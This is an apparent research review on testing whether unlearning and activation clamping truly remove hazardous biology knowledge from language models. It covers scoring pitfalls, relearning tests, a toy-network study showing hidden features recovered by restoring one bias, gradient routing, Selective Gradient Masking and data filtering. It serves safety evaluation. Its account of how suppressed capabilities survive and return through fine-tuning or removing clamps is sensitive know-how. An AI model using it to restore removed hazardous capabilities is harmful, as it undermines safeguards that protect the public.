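A model that has lost knowledge might make mistakes or reply "I don't know" when asked to answer in its own words. If it writes gibberish instead, its low test score doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone, because the same disruption would hide any knowledge that remains. A refusal doesn't show this either, since a model can refuse to give an answer it could still produce.

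Multiple-choice scores are a poor substitute for reading a model's free-text answers. Gao and colleagues tested published steering vectors on two Llama 2 models. A refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice questions but produced no measurable increase in refusals in free text. A sycophancy vector had no useful effect on multiple-choice questions but made free text more sycophantic.

*SteerCheck* similarly found that two scoring methods disagreed about which model met its test conditions. It wrote each of 64 facts into two prompts, one in which the user gets the fact wrong and one in which the user gets it right. A vector that makes a model stick to the facts should help on the first prompt and do no harm on the second. When complete answer choices were scored, Qwen3-14B met both conditions, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite did not, because steering also pushed it to disagree with users who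 were right. When three people rated free-text answers, DeepSeek met both conditions, but Qwen did not improve on the first prompt.

The scoring of answers also needs checking. Luo, Liang and Xuan set a minimum accuracy score of 0.80 for their automatic judge, but it reached only 0.562 against human ratings. In the study by Gao and colleagues, a panel of three judge models agreed closely with people (correlation 0.93). Automatic scoring can therefore work, but a developer has to show that it works on the answers in question. Degenerate text needs particular attention, because a judge trained on normal answers may label it "incorrect", and it would then be counted as forgetting.

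Harmless questions from the same field test whether the edit has removed only the hazardous knowledge or disabled the whole subject. Suppose an edit lowers a model's score on hazardous virology from 60 to 27 percent and its score on school biology from 70 to 30. The edit has probably affected anything that looks like biology. History questions would not reveal this, nor would a general exam with little biology. A developer should also put terms from the hazardous material into harmless questions, as Dang and colleagues did with "SARS-CoV-2".

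Some loss of performance in related subjects is normal even after genuine removal, just as a student who had never studied cells would do worse in medicine. The best comparison is a model trained without the hazardous material, and a loss much larger than that model's counts against the edit.

### Relearning tests

A relearning test fine-tunes the edited model on material from the removed subject and measures how quickly performance returns. If it returns much faster than in a comparable model that never saw the material, the knowledge was probably still there in some form. For example, if a model trained without virology needs 300 steps to reach a given level of performance and the edited model needs 40, those 40 steps mostly made existing knowledge usable again.

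The fine-tuning and test documents should cover different facts, since otherwise the model simply learns the answers during fine-tuning. A small amount of training is more revealing than a large amount, because a model can't learn a whole field from two documents. If an edit has damaged the model's general ability, the model may learn everything slowly, so it has to be compared with a model of similar general ability.

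For an edit applied at run time, the outcome of the test is known in advance. The weights never changed, so removing the clamp restores the original model and its knowledge without any training. A developer can claim that the clamp blocks the knowledge while it is active, but the claim that the model has lost the knowledge is false, whatever the WMDP score.

### Hidden or deleted?

Methods that train the weights do change what the model stores, but they can also leave the knowledge in place and only stop it from showing in the output. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, September 2026) studies this in a network small enough to follow completely. The network compresses 16 made-up features into four numbers and reconstructs them with a ReLU at each output. In the main example, features A and B lie in opposite directions, so projecting out the direction of B also removes A.

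Researchers froze the compression step and trained the network to stop outputting B. The output for B fell almost to zero, and its AUC for distinguishing inputs with B from inputs without it was 0.505, close to chance. They then restored a single number, the bias of the output for B, to its value before this training, and the AUC rose to 0.815.

The signal was still present below the ReLU's threshold. If the score is −1 when B is present and −3 when it is absent, ReLU turns both into 0. Adding 2.5 gives 1.5 and −0.5. ReLU then outputs 1.5 and 0, so the two cases can be distinguished again. The recovery was partial, since the network detected 35.5 percent of the inputs with B at a false alarm rate of about 1 percent.

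Output can increase without the capability recovering. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value also made the output for B active, but it turned −1 and −3 into 1 and 3, so the output was stronger when B was absent (AUC 0.159). Similarly, a model that starts writing about virology again after fine-tuning may only be producing virology-like words, so relearning tests have to measure accuracy.

The result changed when the researchers let the compression step train too. In 30 networks, they trained only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty on B. The weights that carried B into the compressed numbers shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0025, because B had been adding noise to the other predictions. When they set B to zero in the inputs during this training, those weights didn't change.

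Even then, some information about B remained. A probe is a model used to detect a feature from a network's internal numbers. The AUC of a linear probe for B fell from 0.867 to 0.508, close to chance. A more flexible probe made of decision trees still reached 0.718, down from 0.931, and dropped to chance only when the researchers added a little noise to the compressed numbers. Detecting the removed knowledge with a probe is therefore evidence that removal was incomplete, but failing to detect it may only mean that the probe was too weak.

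Samanta and colleagues state that their study does not establish that unlearning works the same way in language models. Their network is tiny, they knew every feature in advance, and the features were statistically independent in these experiments. Facts about viruses are not independent of facts about cells, so training on ordinary biology might preserve hazardous knowledge that training on independent features would gradually remove. The experiment does prove by example that information can survive in a network even when the output shows no sign of it, or when a linear probe performs at chance.

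### Training a part that can be removed

A developer who controls training can make the model store the dangerous knowledge in a known place, so that nobody has to find it afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by controlling which parts of a network learn from which text. Training computes a gradient for each example, which specifies how to change the weights to predict that example better. When an example comes from the topic to be removed, gradient routing blocks or weakens its gradient in chosen parts of the network. The model still uses the whole network to make predictions.

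The version for removing knowledge works as follows:

1. Add new units to the MLP or attention in some of the layers.
2. Train the model from scratch on all the text. On tokens from the forget set, reduce or block learning in the original units of those layers, so that the new units do most of it.
3. Delete the new units.
4. Train for a few more steps on other text to repair the damage from the deletion.

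Routing handles labeling errors better than leaving the forget set out of the training data. If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it as usual. With routing, the new units already respond to the topic, so they also help predict the missed document and reduce the error that other units would otherwise learn to correct. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

One test of gradient routing used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with the stories that mention trees or forests as the forget set. When only some of these stories were labeled, routing removed more of the capability than filtering did, but it also made predictions on the other stories worse. With perfect labels, filtering held up best to retraining. RMU raised the loss on the forget set most at first, but retraining on 64 stories undid most of the increase.

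Their larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "PCR", to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted those units, fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on general text, and then retrained it on two documents from WMDP's biology forget set for 20 steps, keeping the step with the lowest loss. They measured the loss on other documents:

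| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology forget set | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| The same, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| General educational text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deletion alone damaged performance on both general text and biology, with slightly more damage on general text, so a WMDP test at that point would have shown only that the model was broken. After repair and retraining, loss remained 0.182 above its starting value on the forget set but only 0.032 above it on general text. This gap barely changes when the routed tokens are excluded, so the model had not simply learned to avoid 20 words.

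This is evidence of a selective loss that survives a little retraining, which none of the clamping studies provide. The loss is small, though. An increase of 0.182 means that the model assigns the correct next token about 17 percent less probability on average, compared with 3 percent less on general text. Comparing the model with a 0.7-billion-parameter model trained without any text about virology would show how much of the possible loss this is.

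### Selective Gradient Masking and data filtering

The damage from deletion has a likely explanation. During training, the later layers always received output from the routed units, so setting these units to zero gave the later layers input they had never been trained on. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoid much of this problem by training the model with the removable part switched off some of the time. They call the method Selective Gradient Masking, and divide each layer's weights into removable and permanent ones:

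| Training text | While predicting | While learning |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the topic to remove | All weights are active | Only the removable weights change |
| Labeled as other topics | The removable weights are zero | Only the permanent weights change |
| Unlabeled | All weights are active | All weights change |

When training on text about the topic to remove, the method computes every gradient normally, then discards those for the permanent weights. Cloud and colleagues had earlier blocked the signal as it passed back through the network, which also alters what the remaining weights learn. After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero. The permanent weights have already learned to work with the removable weights at zero, so this setting is within their normal range.

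Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. The removable part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer. They compared removing this part with two ways of filtering the training data. The weak filter left out articles labeled as biology, and the strict one also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

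To make the losses easier to interpret, they worked out how much less computing power an unfiltered model would need to do equally well on each subject. High numbers mean that a model knows much less of the subject:

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective Gradient Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

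The negative numbers occur because the filtered models were trained on other subjects in the time saved. Tests on neighboring subjects need a baseline like the weak filter's 7 percent, since that model lost some knowledge of medicine and chemistry only because it wasn't trained on biology. Selective Gradient Masking removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and kept more of the neighboring subjects, but it made training on general knowledge less efficient.

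The researchers also guarded against artificially high losses. If deletion makes a model give almost no probability to words like "enzyme", its loss on biology rises sharply even if it could otherwise use them correctly. They therefore trained one adjustment per vocabulary entry on both biology and other text before measuring the loss. They then checked that the loss had risen across biology tokens generally, not just on a few extreme ones. Both steps would improve studies of activation edits, where very large clamps could easily inflate the loss in the same way.

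They then fine-tuned each model on a half-and-half mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything:

| Method | Steps needed | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

The RMU model recovered its biology knowledge seven times faster than the Selective Gradient Masking model, which is strong evidence that RMU had left much of that knowledge in the weights. Selective Gradient Masking had also made its model slightly worse in general, so a second comparison used filtered models from earlier in training that matched it on general knowledge. In that comparison, the Selective Gradient Masking model needed about as many steps to recover as the weakly filtered model. Its loss fell faster at first, which suggests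 that Selective Gradient Masking had removed some of the biology only superficially.

All these models are far too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, so the evidence consists of losses on Wikipedia text. The method also has to be used from the start of training, and it doesn't prevent a model from using information supplied in a prompt. In a test with English and Spanish stories, labeling errors did become less harmful as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but models in current use are thousands of times larger.

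Shilov and colleagues note that developers of leading models are increasingly adopting data filtering. But a narrow filter can leave much of a capability in place. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of the knowledge behind biological weapons, so a model might learn enough from harmless sources. A filter broad enough to prevent this could make the model useless for biology.

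Filtering is still the easiest of these methods to interpret, because the later layers never receive an unusual activation and there is no edit to switch off. When the model fails at a task, it fails because it lacks the knowledge or skill. The difficulty is finding the right documents to remove. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98 percent of the relevant text, but only 44 percent of what it flags is relevant, so a developer who relies on it discards more than 8 percent of the training data.

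### An ordered checklist

The order matters because an early failure makes later results hard to interpret. If a model writes gibberish about biology, it makes little sense to ask whether its multiple-choice score depends on the order of the options. The table applies the tests to the two studies that clamped features to suppress hazardous biology:

| Test | Result that counts against removal | Farrell and colleagues | Khoriaty and colleagues |
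|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Free-text answers on the topic | Gibberish, refusals or correct answers | Not reported | Failed on the one question reported |
| 2. Harmless questions | A drop much larger than in a model trained without the material | Passed on unrelated subjects, with no result reported for harmless biology | Small drops on MMLU subjects, without that comparison |
| 3. Random directions with an equal effect on ordinary text | A similar drop in the score | Failed in one model and passed in the other, with vectors not matched by effect | Not run |
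| 4. Other answer formats | Accuracy returns, or one letter stays the favorite | Near chance when reordered, on one question | Not reported |
| 5. Scores below chance and confidence | Consistent avoidance of right answers, or certainty about wrong ones | Failed on confidence, on one question | Passed on the score, with confidence not reported |
| 6. Probes of internal activations | A probe can still read the knowledge | Not reported | Not reported |
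| 7. Relearning | Faster return than in a model that never saw the material | Fails by design | Fails by design |

In the model where Farrell and colleagues' clamps passed the random-direction test, the random directions lowered the biology score less than the clamps did and harmed ordinary text more. Weakening the random directions until they did equal harm would probably have widened the gap in biology scores, so the clamps should also pass a stricter test that matches the harm. Khoriaty and colleagues ran no random control. The success of their refusal clamp suggests that their biology clamps would have failed such a test, but the refusal clamp was also larger.

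Neither study passed every test it ran, and both left out several. The easiest missing test to add, listed first in the table, requires only that the clamped models write free-form answers to hazardous and harmless biology questions and that someone with suitable expertise read them.
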